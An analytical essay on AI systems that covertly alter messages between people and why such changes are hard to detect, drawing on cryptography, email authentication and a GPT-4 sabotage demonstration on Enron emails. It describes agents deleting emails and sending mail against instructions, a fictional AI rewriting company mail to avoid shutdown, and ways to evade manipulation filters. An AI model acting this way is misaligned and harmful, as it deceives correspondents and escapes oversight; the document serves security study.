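# AI systems that secretly alter messages between people, and why the alteration is hard to detect

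## What it means to alter a message between two people

Message alteration means changing the content of a message after its author has finished it and before its recipient reads it, without the author's knowledge. Anyone who handled a letter or telegram on its way could do this. Many of the programs that people use to write, send, translate and summarise messages now include AI systems, and a language model can reword a sentence so that it still sounds like its author. A system with access to two people's messages, and perhaps to their social profiles, could therefore change what each receives from the other while both believe they are talking directly. Researchers have mostly studied separately how someone gets between two correspondents, how language models shift the meaning of a text, and whether readers notice.

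Suppose two colleagues, Ana and Ben, are arranging a meeting. Ana writes "I can do Thursday, but I need the figures first". Ben reads "I can do Thursday if you finally send the figures". The altered message still mentions Thursday and the figures, but "finally" implies that Ben is late, which turns Ana's stated need into a reproach. Ana's sent folder still shows her own words, so she and Ben have different copies of the message.

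Each copy looks normal on its own, and only someone who compares the two can see the change. Ana and Ben have no obvious reason to do so. If Ben complains about her tone, Ana will probably check her sent folder, find nothing rude in it and conclude that he is touchy. Ben's reply may quote the message as he received it, so to stay hidden, the intermediary has to restore Ana's wording in the quote before the reply reaches her.

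### The operations open to an intermediary

Security engineers described most of these operations long before language models existed. *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I* (Paulson, 2022) quotes Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder's starting assumption from the 1970s that an intruder with a computer on every communication path "can alter or copy parts of messages, replay messages, or emit false material". *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), a manual for people who write internet standards, gives each attack a name and an example. In its example of modification, an attacker waits for a customer to order goods, then leaves the customer's credit card number in place and replaces the delivery address with his own. The order goes through because most of it is genuine.

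The change to Ana's sentence is a modification of the same kind. The other operations would look like this:

- Insertion: Ben receives an extra message, "Please copy in your manager from now on", and Ana's sent folder holds nothing that corresponds to it.
- Deletion: Ben receives nothing and takes Ana for rude. Or the intermediary cuts only the second half, Ben reads "I can do Thursday", and he turns up without the figures. Every word he read was Ana's.
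- Delay: the message arrives intact on Thursday evening.
- Reordering: Ben has asked whether Thursday suits her and then whether he should invite Carla. Ana answers "Yes" and, in a separate message, "Rather not". With the answers swapped, she has declined Thursday and invited Carla.

Replaying a message also counts as altering it. An intermediary could deliver this week's "I can do Thursday" again next week, and Rescorla and Korver point out that a replay attacker doesn't need to understand the message.

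Crude forms of delay and reordering also take little understanding, but slipping "finally" into a sentence takes some grasp of what Ben owes Ana and how she usually writes. A human forger has that grasp but can only read so many conversations. A language model removes much of that limit, which is the main reason to treat an AI intermediary as more than a faster version of an old attack.

### Confidentiality, integrity and authentication

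Communication security covers more than privacy, though people often treat it all as a privacy issue. Rescorla and Korver separate three goals. Confidentiality means that unintended listeners cannot learn the content. Integrity means that Ben receives the same data Ana sent. Authentication means that Ben is communicating with the party he intended to.

The goals can fail independently. If an administrator reads Ana's sentence without changing it, the sentence loses confidentiality but keeps its integrity. If an intermediary replays an encrypted message that it cannot read, the message stays confidential, but the conversation now includes a repeat that the sender didn't send. If a stranger opens an account in Ana's name and writes to Ben, the message may arrive unaltered, but its integrity doesn't help Ben much because Ana didn't write it.

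A man-in-the-middle attack exploits that last gap. The attacker poses as Ben to Ana and as Ana to Ben, and relays messages between them. The attacker can change a sentence before passing it on, even if the connections from Ana to the attacker and from the attacker to Ben both have perfect integrity. Rescorla and Korver therefore classify this as an attack on the identity of the parties, and warn that many techniques for protecting a data stream do not stop it.

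They also describe a property called non-repudiation, which matters once Ana and Ben start to argue. Even when Ben can be sure that a message came from Ana unchanged, he cannot necessarily prove it to anyone else. In a dispute about who wrote "finally", a manager would see two ordinary-looking records that contradict each other.

The 2003 manual assumes that an attacker has nearly complete control of the channel but that the devices at either end are not compromised. It describes defending a conversation when one of the devices is compromised as "extraordinarily difficult". The assumption about the devices fits AI assistants badly. Users deliberately give an assistant access to their mail, and an assistant that drafts or summarises it usually works at the endpoint, the device and application where the message exists unencrypted.

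### Where an AI system could stand

An AI system's position determines which copies of a message it can change, and therefore how long the copies can differ. In the table, Ana is the sender and Ben is the recipient.

| Position | What it controls | What stays outside its control |
|---|---|---|
| Mail or chat server | Ben's delivered copy, and Ana's sent copy if the same server stores her mailbox; under end-to-end encryption, only whether and when messages arrive | Copies that the two devices keep for themselves |
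| Writing assistant | Ana's text before it leaves | Her sent folder, which normally shows the text as it went out, changes included |
| Reading assistant or summariser | The version Ben reads first | The stored original, if Ben opens it |
| Translation layer | The version in Ben's language | The original, which Ben may be unable to read |
| Infected device | Everything that this device sends, receives and displays | What the other person's device displays and stores |
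| Hijacked account | New messages in the owner's name, and the contents of the owner's mailbox | Messages already in the other person's mailbox |
| Relay through lookalike addresses | Every message that passes, in both directions | Both sent folders, which keep the true words next to a false address |

A writing assistant is poorly placed to alter messages secretly. If it changes a sentence before Ana presses send, she can find the change in her sent folder. It can make her copy differ from Ben's only if it also handles the sending or the display of what she sent. With a summariser, Ben can find the change by clicking through to the original, although the point of a summary is that he doesn't have to. A translation layer is better placed than either, because Ben can open Ana's original and still miss the change if he can't read her language.

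Malware has already shown senders and recipients different versions of the same message without using a language model. The security company ESET's report *Not so private messaging* (2023) described the first clippers built into messaging apps, inside doctored versions of WhatsApp and Telegram. A clipper is malicious software that replaces payment addresses with the attacker's own. According to the trade site Cyber Security News, the WhatsApp version kept showing the sender the correct address while the recipient saw the attacker's, but the Telegram version showed the sender the attacker's address after a restart, which gave an attentive victim a chance to notice the swap. The software could replace cryptocurrency addresses without understanding the conversation because they have a recognisable format.

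What a server can do to a message depends largely on encryption. *The Messaging Layer Security (MLS) Architecture*, from the internet standards body the Internet Engineering Task Force, considers the case of a fully compromised delivery server. End-to-end encryption should keep such a server from reading messages, rewriting them or injecting false ones. The server can still delete messages by refusing to forward them, and users can only partly detect this without a separate channel.

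Assistants may also see more than their users expect. Fox News' *Why the Microsoft 365 Copilot bug matters for data security* reports that, from late January 2026, an error led Microsoft's assistant to summarise confidential mail in users' Sent Items and Drafts. Microsoft said that nobody gained access to information they were not already authorised to see. The error did not change any messages, but an assistant that can read those folders could answer Ana when she asks, "What did I write to Ben?" Her intact copy no longer protects her if she relies on that answer instead of opening the folder.

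### On whose behalf the system acts

Communication researchers call the ordinary, open version of this arrangement AI-mediated communication. Hancock, Naaman and Levy, in their paper of that title, define it as mediated exchanges between people in which software acts "on behalf of a communicator" by changing, extending or writing messages to serve a communicative or interpersonal goal. Suggested replies, grammar correction and machine translation all qualify. The definition excludes conversations with assistants such as Siri, which represent nobody, and algorithms that only rank or filter what people see.

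AI systems that alter messages between people differ along several dimensions. Magnitude is the extent of the change, from a corrected spelling to a whole new message. Media type is text, audio or video, and synchronicity is whether people converse live or read messages later. The optimisation goal is what the system tunes the message for, such as sounding trustworthy or dominant. Autonomy is how far the system works without the sender's supervision, and role orientation is whether it serves the sender or the receiver.

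The change to Ana's message is easy to place on most of these dimensions. It is a small text edit, made with full autonomy in an asynchronous exchange. Its magnitude is a poor guide to the damage, since one adverb causes most of it. Neither correspondent knows the optimisation goal. Role orientation does not apply, because the system serves neither Ana nor Ben. Secret alteration therefore fails the condition "on behalf of a communicator" and falls outside the definition, even though the software may be identical to software that meets it.

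Findings about AI-mediated communication may not fully apply here, because in that research somebody in the conversation normally chose the tool and can take responsibility for what it wrote. Ben has nobody to blame except Ana. Hancock and colleagues mention earlier research in which readers held the writer, not the spellchecker, responsible for spelling errors. Ben would probably hold Ana responsible for "finally" in the same way.

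Some cases are hard to classify. Suppose Ben has told his mail program to remove hostile phrasing from everything he receives. The program alters Ana's message without her knowledge, but it acts on Ben's behalf and he knows he is reading an edited version. In the full scenario, neither person knows about the alteration. An assistant that works for both its user and its maker is harder to classify. In Stanford HAI's *When AI Writes Your Email* (2020), Hancock asks of an agent that belongs to Google: "does it have a separate interest adverse to my interest?" If it does, it may act on the user's behalf in most messages but not in a few, and the user would have trouble telling which.

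### Impersonation, phishing and disinformation

Dolev and Yao's *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* describes an "active saboteur" who may impersonate a user or alter a message in transit. The two often occur together, as in the lookalike relay, but the difference shows once someone gets suspicious. An impersonator writes to Ben as Ana when Ana has written nothing. Phishing usually works this way, with the attacker posing as a trusted sender and asking for a password or a payment. Ben can expose an impersonator by ringing Ana and asking, "Did you write to me about Thursday?"

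If the recipient asks Ana whether she sent the altered message, she will say yes, because she did write about Thursday and the figures. The usual advice to confirm with the sender fails unless the two of them compare the exact wording over a second channel that the intermediary does not control.

Altering a private message differs from mass disinformation in its audience. A false story that reaches a million people also reaches some who know better and can refute it publicly, but only Ben reads the altered version of Ana's message.

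In related research, *Injecting Falsehoods* (2025) studies an attacker who changes the question a person sends to a chatbot, so that the chatbot answers incorrectly when it would otherwise have been right. As in the case of Ana and Ben, an intermediary changes the message, but there is no second person whose words and reputation are at stake.

### When an alteration is manipulation

A faulty translation alters a message, but few people would call it manipulation. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) sort existing accounts of manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They are concerned with manipulation that a system's designers did not intend.

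A system has an incentive for some behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward during training. For example, a mail assistant trained to get its users quick replies has an incentive to include "finally" if the word makes people like Ben answer sooner. Carroll and colleagues stress that a system may never act on an incentive, and that a system without one could still behave manipulatively by chance.

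They use intent to separate accidents from patterns. In their definition, a system has intent when it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, which they add implies nothing about a mind or moral status. A summariser that garbles Ana's tone once has made an error, but if it sharpens her tone whenever Ben is slow and stops when he speeds up, the behaviour looks intentional. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent, and none of the proposed tests could establish it from a single altered message.

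Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. On this account, someone who is aware of the influence is being persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. It is unclear whether, for influence to be covert, a person must be unaware of the system's training, how it makes decisions, or its presence. Ben doesn't know there is a system, so his case is covert on any of these readings.

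That also limits one kind of defence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) presents an interface that labels a chatbot's manipulative tactics and hidden incentives turn by turn, for users who know they are talking to a chatbot. A similar tool running over Ben's inbox might well flag the word "finally", but it would attribute the word to Ana.

Carroll and colleagues discuss a counterfactual test for harm, under which an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. The test is hard to apply to a recommender system because nobody knows what the user would have come to believe without the recommendations. It is easier to apply to an altered message, since Ana's sent folder preserves what Ben would have read, but it still requires a value judgement about what counts as better off. If the system had softened her sentence to "Thursday works, could you send the figures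 beforehand?" and the meeting had gone better for it, a definition that requires harm might not cover the change, while one based on bypassed autonomy probably would.

The altered message does not have to be false either. Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, and note that true statements can also be used to manipulate. Cutting Ana's message down to "I can do Thursday" would be an example.

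### Who might do it

The clearest example of someone who alters messages is a criminal after money, as with the clippers. ThaiCERT's *Cheap Android Phones from China Found Preloaded with Trojanized WhatsApp and Telegram* (2025) describes a later case, in which researchers at the security company Doctor Web found that some low-cost phones left the factory with the address-swapping apps already installed, so victims had to do little wrong.

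A platform operator would not need to break in, because it already runs the server and often the assistant. Its motive could be as ordinary as keeping people on the service. A state could compel an operator to cooperate, or take over a device or account itself. It might care less about any one message than about whether two people keep trusting each other.

The remaining possibility is that an AI system acts without anyone's instruction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* recounts how Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, but to take no action until she told it to. The agent deleted hundreds of emails. Yue said it had compressed its working history because the inbox was too large, and had lost her instruction in the process. In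 the same month, February 2026, NDTV reported that Anthropic had disclosed in a risk assessment that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had sent emails without permission.

These incidents were cases of deletion and insertion that nobody had told the systems to carry out. Yue noticed at once, partly because it is easy to see emails disappearing from an inbox. Neither report describes a system rewording one person's message to another. A demonstration on the archived emails of the energy company Enron covers that case.

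## Published scenarios of an AI that rewrites other people's messages

In March 2024 the US researchers Feldman, Dant and Foulds proposed in *Killer Apps* that a language model could slowly disable an organisation by rewording its email. They describe a class of "AI weapons" that would work on people's psychology and habits instead of using physical force. Such a weapon would make many small changes, each fitted to its target, and might take a long time to have any visible effect.

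### A wartime manual and an Enron email

The method comes from the *Simple Sabotage Field Manual* (1944), published by the Office of Strategic Services, a forerunner of the CIA. The office wanted ordinary people in enemy territory to obstruct work in ways that looked like incompetence. The CIA's *The Art of Simple Sabotage* (2019) mentions annoying telephone operators, befuddling middle managers and blundering factory workers. InsideHook's *Simple Sabotage* quotes the manual's advice to change one letter in a telegram, so that "minimum" becomes "miximum" and the recipient can't tell whether the sender meant minimum or maximum. Somebody then has to send another telegram or place a long-distance call. The damage is this extra work, and the saboteur gains nothing from the message itself.

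The attacker that Feldman and colleagues describe has the same purpose and isn't trying to steal files. The malware stays hidden for as long as possible while remote operators adjust the language model's behavior as circumstances change. Feldman and colleagues compare this with Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that placed malicious code in American civilian and government computers, probably to slow a military response over Taiwan.

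To adapt tactics meant for telegraph operators to software, the researchers loaded the manual into a program that finds relevant passages and passes them to a language model. They then asked GPT-4 how a hidden AI program might apply such tactics in an office. The answers included cluttering agendas with irrelevant topics, adding steps to approval processes, sending documents to the wrong people and impersonating employees. The researchers tested another of the suggestions, subtly altering the wording of emails, on messages from the public Enron email archive.

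The published example is a message from October 2000 in which Mario Hurtado of Duke Energy asks Don Miller at Enron for documents about a plant called Lincoln, including the protocol of a May 2000 emissions test by a firm called Mostardi & Platt. GPT-4's version changes the plant to Washington, the test month to June and the firm to Mostardi & Rossi. It also changes a breakdown at unit 7 on 5 July to one at unit 8 on 6 August, and adds requests for five years of safety reports and incident records and for documents on the plant's energy use.

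The added requests look like much more effective sabotage than the changed names. Miller would probably have queried "Washington", especially as "Lincoln" was still in the subject line. But a buyer or regulator might well ask for five years of incident records, and collecting them could take somebody days. Feldman and colleagues add that such a request may set a precedent, so that people keep asking for the same records. They report good preliminary results with a filter that flags phishing emails by their emotional content, but Hurtado's altered email has none.

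In another experiment, GPT-4 altered the comments that programmers leave in code to explain their work to each other. It made the comments harder to follow and slipped in mistakes. In the printed example, a line that calculates a mean has a comment above it describing a median. Automated tests can't catch this because comments have no effect when a program runs. Email has the same weakness, since no automated test checks whether a sentence still means what its author intended.

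The demonstration is weak evidence. Feldman and colleagues report that GPT-4 consistently followed their instructions, but they give no success rate. They didn't show the altered emails to any human readers, so their claim that detection would be nearly impossible without careful cross-checking is untested. They also assumed the emails could be intercepted and didn't build a system to do it. The model was a March 2023 version of GPT-4, which is now very old. Newer models can presumably rewrite emails better, but that doesn't show whether Miller would have noticed the changes.

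The paper's most important idea for secret alteration is a system that Feldman and colleagues describe in a few sentences but did not build. A language model that can operate other programs, such as a database and a mail system, could store two copies of every message and show the author the original and everyone else the manipulated version. This would deliberately create and maintain differing copies like those in Ana and Ben's case.

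They also thought that people would probably run such a weapon, much as Russian military intelligence ran its X-Agent malware, because an autonomous one might target the citizens or leaders of the country that released it.

### The same idea as a short story

*Organizational Lobotomy* (Feldman, 2025) presents the idea as fiction. *Communications of the ACM* published the story under "Opinion", but the company and the war in it are invented. Feldman also led the work on *Killer Apps*, so the story adds no independent support, but it shows what he thinks the attack would look like from inside.

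The narrator, Neema, founded a forecasting company called Ujao with her friend Austin. After the company predicts a war between China and India to the day, somebody leaks its internal messages. Austin grows paranoid, dismisses people he no longer trusts and listens to new advisers, who help push Neema out. The forecasts decline into "overpriced guesswork". Later a radio reporter tells her that an AI program hidden on Ujao's servers may have been changing and inventing internal messages to exploit the weaknesses of those in charge.

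In *Organizational Lobotomy*, Neema objects that Ujao had good security, particularly against data theft, and the reporter answers that the program wasn't trying to steal anything. This is the story's most useful point, and it applies outside fiction. A tool that watches for large amounts of data leaving a network won't detect a sentence being changed inside it. The rest of the story is less helpful than it seems, because Neema never sees an altered message next to its original, and the leaks alone could explain much of Austin's behaviour. By the end, she cannot tell whether the program influenced her own decision to leave.

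### What has to be true

As an argument, the scenario needs six premises:

1. An intruder, or a system already in place, can reach messages on their way between two people.
2. It can reword them so that they still sound like their authors.
3. It knows enough about the relationship to choose changes that matter.
4. It can keep each person's view of the conversation consistent.
5. The two people don't compare their copies by some other route.
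6. Many small harms add up to a large one.

An intruder can't read or alter messages if they are end-to-end encrypted, neither device is compromised and each person has the other's real key. An intruder may also have access to only some of the channels two people use. If Ana and Ben use email, a chat program and a shared calendar from three different companies, an intruder with access only to the email has to make any altered message agree with chat and calendar records it can't change.

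The premise that the model can rewrite a message plausibly fails if the rewrite contains traces of the model's own writing. For example, GPT-4 replaced Hurtado's "plant" with "facility" and corrected his misspelling of Illinois without flagging the change. It is probably the safest of the premises for a single message rewritten by a current model, but Ben may have years of experience with Ana's writing.

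The intruder would know too little about the relationship if people rarely write down what matters between them. A mailbox may show that Ben was late sending his figures in March, but it may not show that Ana's own department had lost them and that she and Ben still joke about it. In that case, the word "finally" would make him laugh.

Consistency breaks when a copy exists that the intruder can't reach, such as a printout, a backup or the preview on a locked phone. Each extra recipient makes such a copy more likely. The two people still have to compare their versions to notice the change, though this may happen by accident, as when Ana reads her message aloud in a meeting or shares her screen. If people routinely confirmed important wording by telephone, the fifth premise would be false for those messages.

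The claim that small harms accumulate has the least support. People forget minor irritations, and an office that already loses emails and misreads instructions may not run noticeably worse with a few more errors. The 1944 manual can't settle the question because it contains advice, not results, and Feldman and colleagues don't measure accumulation either.

Multiplying six separate probabilities would be misleading, because the premises tend to be true or false together. Someone who controls a company's mail server may get access, an archive of everyone's relationships and both copies of most messages at once. But a single phone call can make both the fourth and fifth premises false.

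### Objections

A criminal who can edit a company's mail can make more money from theft than from sowing confusion. Changing one account number can be enough, and in one case edited emails brought thieves 1 million dollars. A thief needs to know little about the relationship and has to keep the copies consistent for perhaps a few days. There is therefore good reason to expect most maliciously altered messages to concern payments. This reasoning applies less to a hostile state or a competitor, which benefits from weakening the target, but they have quicker ways to do that, such as wiping the servers or publishing the archive. Slowly rewording messages makes sense only for an attacker who values staying hidden more than speed.

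Each additional edit lowers an attacker's chance of staying hidden. If every altered message has the same independent chance p of exposing the operation, the chance of staying undetected through n messages is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, that chance is about 37% for 100 messages and less than 1% for 500. When p is 0.1%, it is about 61% for 500 messages. An attacker who relies on small harms adding up needs many edits, so the plan depends on p being tiny.

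Feldman and colleagues reply that people take odd requests for ordinary bureaucracy, and experiments do suggest that readers often miss altered words. Noticing something strange is also far from suspecting an intruder. But p probably isn't constant, because some edits leave far more to cover up than others.

The Enron email shows how changing the content of a message can force the intermediary to alter the reply too. If Miller replies that he has no files on Washington, the intermediary has to turn this into a sensible answer about Lincoln, a plant he hasn't mentioned. If he sends five years of incident records, the intermediary has to remove the attachments or explain to Hurtado why he is getting them. Changes of tone require fewer follow-up alterations. If Ben answers Ana's supposed reproach with a curt "Fine", the intermediary can pass it on unchanged, and the bad feeling between them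 becomes real.

People also repair misunderstandings all the time. If Ben asks by email what Ana meant, the intermediary can alter the question or the answer, but a call will usually settle it. The wartime saboteur wanted to cause such calls, though they would defeat someone trying to make two colleagues fall out. The best reply to this objection is probably that people ask about facts more readily than about respect. Miller would ask which plant Hurtado meant, whereas Ben may never ask Ana whether she meant to be rude. This sounds right, but Feldman and colleagues don't test it.

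Even an edit that nobody notices may do nothing, or the opposite of what the attacker wanted. The word "finally" might sting Ben into sending the figures within the hour. In *Organizational Lobotomy*, Austin suspects his staff, but a founder worried about leaks could just as easily have hired investigators to search the mail servers. This unpredictability is less of a problem for a saboteur, because almost any disorder will do and the replies show which edits are working. Anyone who wants a particular outcome has to predict how two people will react to each other several messages ahead. The most plausible version of the scenario is therefore a modest one, in which a patient attacker already inside an organisation's mail wants disorder and mostly changes tone and workload.

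### Systems that pursue goals of their own

In those scenarios people direct the attack. In an earlier one, William Hertling's novel *Avogadro Corp* (2011), they lose control of the software. Hertling summarises the plot in *The lost kickstarter campaign* (2014). An internet company is developing ELOPe, a feature that makes emails more persuasive, but it uses so many servers that an executive threatens to shut it down. The lead developer tells the software to maximise the project's success, and it begins to filter the company's mail and secretly change any message that mentions ELOPe.

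According to the review in Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2014), ELOPe chooses its wording by analysing the recipient's earlier exchanges with other correspondents, so it gets the knowledge of relationships it needs from the mail service. The project soon has 5,000 extra servers, and people who look into it too closely are locked out of their accounts. Because "paper doesn't change", an auditor who works from print-outs finds the discrepancies.

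A human gave ELOPe its goal. The goal is the system's own only in that nobody directs how ELOPe pursues it or can easily stop ELOPe. The novel also gives a better motive than confusion, since a system that needs servers has a reason to rewrite the emails in which people decide who gets them. But Hertling simply has the persuasion succeed, and the objection about steering applies fully to ELOPe.

Later scenarios of AI takeover are more general. TakeOverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* describes a system that uses communication, social engineering and long-term planning to achieve its goals, and presents this as one of many possible courses that nobody can predict exactly. Such a system might also rewrite private messages, but this adds a further conjecture to a scenario that is already conjectural.

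*Another (outer) alignment failure story*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a related scenario. People train AI systems to produce results that look good to them, and the systems end up seizing the cameras and sensors people use to check on the world. Christiano calls the story informal and its outcome worse than he expects. The systems falsify people's view of the world more than their view of each other, but a discussion in the comments is closer to the case of Ana and Ben.

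### Whether a filter could tell

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about AI risk, asked what would stop AI-powered propaganda from driving everybody in that world mad. Christiano answered that automated systems would look at most messages before he did and report their intended effect. He said senders would also put down deposits or accept legal liability for the harm they caused.

Dai then described a harder case. An attacker tells an AI assistant to converse with Christiano in the attacker's name, for years if necessary, until he adopts some ideology, and to avoid anything his filters might flag. The filters would have to distinguish this from an ordinary conversation about philosophy. Dai suggested that they might model what an uncompromised Dai would naturally say and flag anything else, but he noted that someone who honestly changed his mind would then look compromised. That person's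 own assistant might warn him that saying so would get him blocked, and people would end up exchanging only the thoughts that filters predicted.

Christiano preferred to judge messages by their effects. He thought recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as composing one. If an attacker generates several things a person might plausibly say and sends the one most likely to move the reader towards conclusion X, an equally capable defender can predict that effect. The defender can't tell at first whether the effect is chance or manipulation, but after a few such messages it will notice that the reader's errors consistently favour X.

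Christiano granted that this defence has a gap. The defender never sees the messages the attacker generated and discarded, so it may be unable to tell a manipulative selection from a good reason to believe a claim. He thought this could happen only where the right conclusion depends on things that other people know but the reader and his AI do not. He suspected the wider problem might be too hard for civilisation to cope with, though it didn't seem particularly hard to him in principle, and he compared it to computer security.

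Secret alteration seems to fall into that gap. Ana knows whether she is annoyed with Ben, but his filter doesn't have that information. It can predict that "finally" will sting, but so would a genuine reproach, which Ben ought to hear. Dai's kind of filter would do little better at detecting one adverb that Ana might well have used herself. If it had learned her habits from a mailbox that the intruder had been editing for months, it would classify the edited messages as normal for her.

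In another way, Ben's filter has an easier task than Christiano's, because Ana's sent folder still has her original sentence. A filter that could securely compare the sent and received copies wouldn't have to recognise manipulation.

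## What security theory says about detecting alteration

Ana and Ben could expose an altered message by comparing their copies, but they have to communicate to compare them. If Ana emails Ben her original sentence, whoever changed it the first time can change it again. Cryptographers have worked on this problem since the 1970s and can state fairly exactly what two people need to detect a change.

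### A relay with two keys

Encryption once required a secret key that both people had agreed on in advance. Diffie and Hellman (1976), in *New Directions in Cryptography*, showed how two strangers can create one over a line that anybody can listen to. Everyone uses the same two public numbers, a prime q and a base α. Ana picks a secret number, raises α to that power, divides by q and sends Ben the remainder. Ben does the same with his own secret number. Each then raises the number they received to the power of their own secret and divides by q again. Both get the same remainder, which is their key. If q is large enough, a listener who hears both of the remainders they sent has no known practical way to work out the secrets on an ordinary computer.

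Real systems use enormous numbers, but small ones show the arithmetic. Let q be 23 and α be 5. If Ana's secret is 6, she sends 8, and if Ben's is 15, he sends 19. Both get 2 as their key. Now suppose an intermediary controls the line and has the secret 13, which gives the public number 21:

1. Ana sends 8. The intermediary keeps it and sends Ben 21.
2. Ben sends 19. The intermediary keeps it and sends Ana 21.
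3. Ana combines 21 with her secret and gets the key 18. The intermediary combines her 8 with its own secret and also gets 18.
4. Ben gets the key 7 in the same way, and so does the intermediary.
5. Ana encrypts her sentence about Thursday with 18. The intermediary decrypts it, slips in "finally", encrypts the result with 7 and passes it on.

Ben's software decrypts the message without an error because he and the intermediary share a key. Rivest and Shamir (1984) wrote in *How to Expose an Eavesdropper* that the false key "looks just as legal" as the true ones. If the two correspondents can't authenticate the keys they receive, they can't tell whether an intermediary is on the line. Anything Ana might use to check arrives over the same line. If she writes "The number I got from you was 21, is that right?", the intermediary changes 21 to 19, and Ben says yes.

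Rivest and Shamir assumed that an attacker could find and change every such mention of a key in real time. That was generous to the attacker in 1984, but a language model makes it much more realistic, even if Ana spells the number out or hides it in a joke.

An eavesdropper who only wants to read messages can pass them on unchanged. If an intermediary rewrites messages between two people, Ana and Ben, they may notice an odd phrase or a reply that doesn't fit, but the only clues are in the content. The intermediary also has to intercept every message. Oregon State University's *The Man in the Middle* points out that if one gets through, the recipient receives text encrypted with a key they don't have. This could happen by accident if Ben's phone switches to a network the intermediary doesn't control.

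### Forcing the intermediary to guess

Rivest and Shamir also proposed a way to expose an intermediary without a trusted list of keys. Ana encrypts a message but sends only the first half of the result. Ben replies with the first half of his own encrypted message, and then they exchange the second halves. Nobody can decrypt half a message, so the intermediary has to send Ben something before it can read what Ana wrote. It can't forward her half, because Ben's key won't decrypt her message, so it has to invent one. By the time it can read the real message, it can no longer change the invented one.

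The intermediary could try sending dummy messages first and then delivering each real message a round late. But a question that Ana asks in round 5 would then reach Ben in round 6, and his answer from round 7 would reach her in round 8. Rivest and Shamir expected people to notice the delay.

This doesn't carry over well to email, because the scheme needs both people to have something to say at the same moment, and Ben normally reads Ana's message before he answers it. In that case only careful timing can reveal the relay, and nothing can reveal it if Ana expects no answer. The scheme also relies on Ana recognising that an invented message isn't Ben's. Rivest and Shamir imagined two executives who knew each other's voices, and conceded that an intermediary might imitate one of them well enough. A model with access to years of Ben's mail would imitate him better than they had reason to expect,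 although inventing a message from him is still harder than rewording one he wrote.

### A key that somebody has checked

To detect the relay, Ana needs one piece of genuine information that reached her by a route the intermediary doesn't control. If Ben tells her in person that his public number is 19, she can see that her software has 21 and know that the number was changed.

Messaging apps let people check each other's encryption keys by comparing a string of digits or scanning a code from each other's screens. Without a check like this, the two sides get "no cryptographic guarantee as to who they are communicating with", according to Signal's *The PQXDH Key Agreement Protocol*. After the check, even a malicious server can't reword their messages. Teng and Rasmussen's *Defending Against Attack on the Cloned* (2024) notes that few people make the comparison regularly. Some services now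 try to automate part of the check with public records of keys.

The check can also mislead Ana if she does it with the wrong person. Signal describes an attacker, Charlie, who presents Bob's key to Alice as his own. Alice's app then reports a match, and the messages she means for Charlie go to Bob.

A digital signature protects individual messages if the recipient has the sender's genuine public key. In Diffie and Hellman's version, Ana transforms her message with a secret key, and anyone can reverse the transformation with the matching public key. When Ben recovers her sentence this way, he knows that only the holder of the secret key could have signed it. An intermediary can write a sentence containing "finally", but it can't sign that sentence as Ana. It can still give Ben its own public key under her name, which is why Diffie and Hellman thought it crucial to protect the directory of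 public keys from unauthorised changes.

A valid signature doesn't rule out a replay, in which an old message is sent again, so Diffie and Hellman wanted the protected text to include the date and time. A signature also doesn't help detect a deleted message, because the recipient has nothing to verify.

Signatures would also help if Ana and Ben later argued about what she wrote, because Ben could show a manager exactly what Ana had signed. Signal deliberately avoids creating such evidence. It aims for deniability, which means that neither person gets a proof of the conversation that they could publish. Either of them could forge a convincing transcript with their own keys, so a transcript proves little to anyone else. This protects people whose private messages leak, but it also leaves Ana and Ben with nothing conclusive to show a manager.

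### What a pass means in ordinary email

Most people don't compare keys or sign their email personally. Their mail providers rely on three checks that work between organisations:

- The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) lets a receiving server check whether the server delivering a message may send mail for the domain in its return address. The domain is the part of an email address after the @ sign.
- DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) lets a domain attach a signature covering the body and selected header lines.
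- Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC) compares the domain that passed either check with the domain in the "From" line the reader sees.

Under the current standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), a pass shows that the domain's owner authorised its use for that message. It does not show that the message is safe or welcome. A pass requires only one of the other two checks, SPF or DKIM, to succeed. If only SPF succeeds, no signature has protected the message's wording.

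DKIM protects a message's wording only "between signing and verifying", according to the notes in kilabit.info's *RFC 5863 DKIM DEVOPS*. The server at Ana's company usually signs her message after she has pressed send. *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011) separates the signer's identity from that of the supposed author, and allows the signer to be the author's organisation, a relay or an agent. Someone who changes Ana's sentence on her company's server before that server signs it therefore gets a valid signature on the changed version, as does someone who writes from her account.

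If the change happens in Ben's mailbox after verification, a second check of the stored message should fail. But there is little reason for his mail program to run one, and Ana's company may have withdrawn the public key by then.

The lookalike relay doesn't need to tamper with anything that Ana's company signed. Suppose an attacker registers a domain that has "rn" where the company's has "m", publishes the right records for it and signs the altered message properly. All three checks correctly pass, because the message did come from the domain in the "From" line. Herr and Levine state that DMARC doesn't address visually similar domains or misleading display names. It doesn't analyse content or authenticate individual people either.

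A failed check is also poor evidence of tampering, because legitimate mail can fail, for example when a mailing list adds a footer. The receiving organisation can decide what to do with mail that fails.

### Editing outside the encrypted stretch

End-to-end encryption protects a message from the time Ana's app encrypts it until Ben's app decrypts it. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) describes integrity as a guarantee against undetectable changes "during transit". That guarantee doesn't cover software that edits the message before encryption or after decryption, so the keys match and every signature is valid even though Ben reads altered text.

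A signature can even make things worse for Ana. If the edit happens on her device before signing, the signature covers the altered sentence, and Ben can use it as proof to their manager that she wrote it. If the edit happens on Ben's device, the signature covers her original words, but his screen shows different ones. He might discover this by opening the message on a second device that doesn't run the same software.

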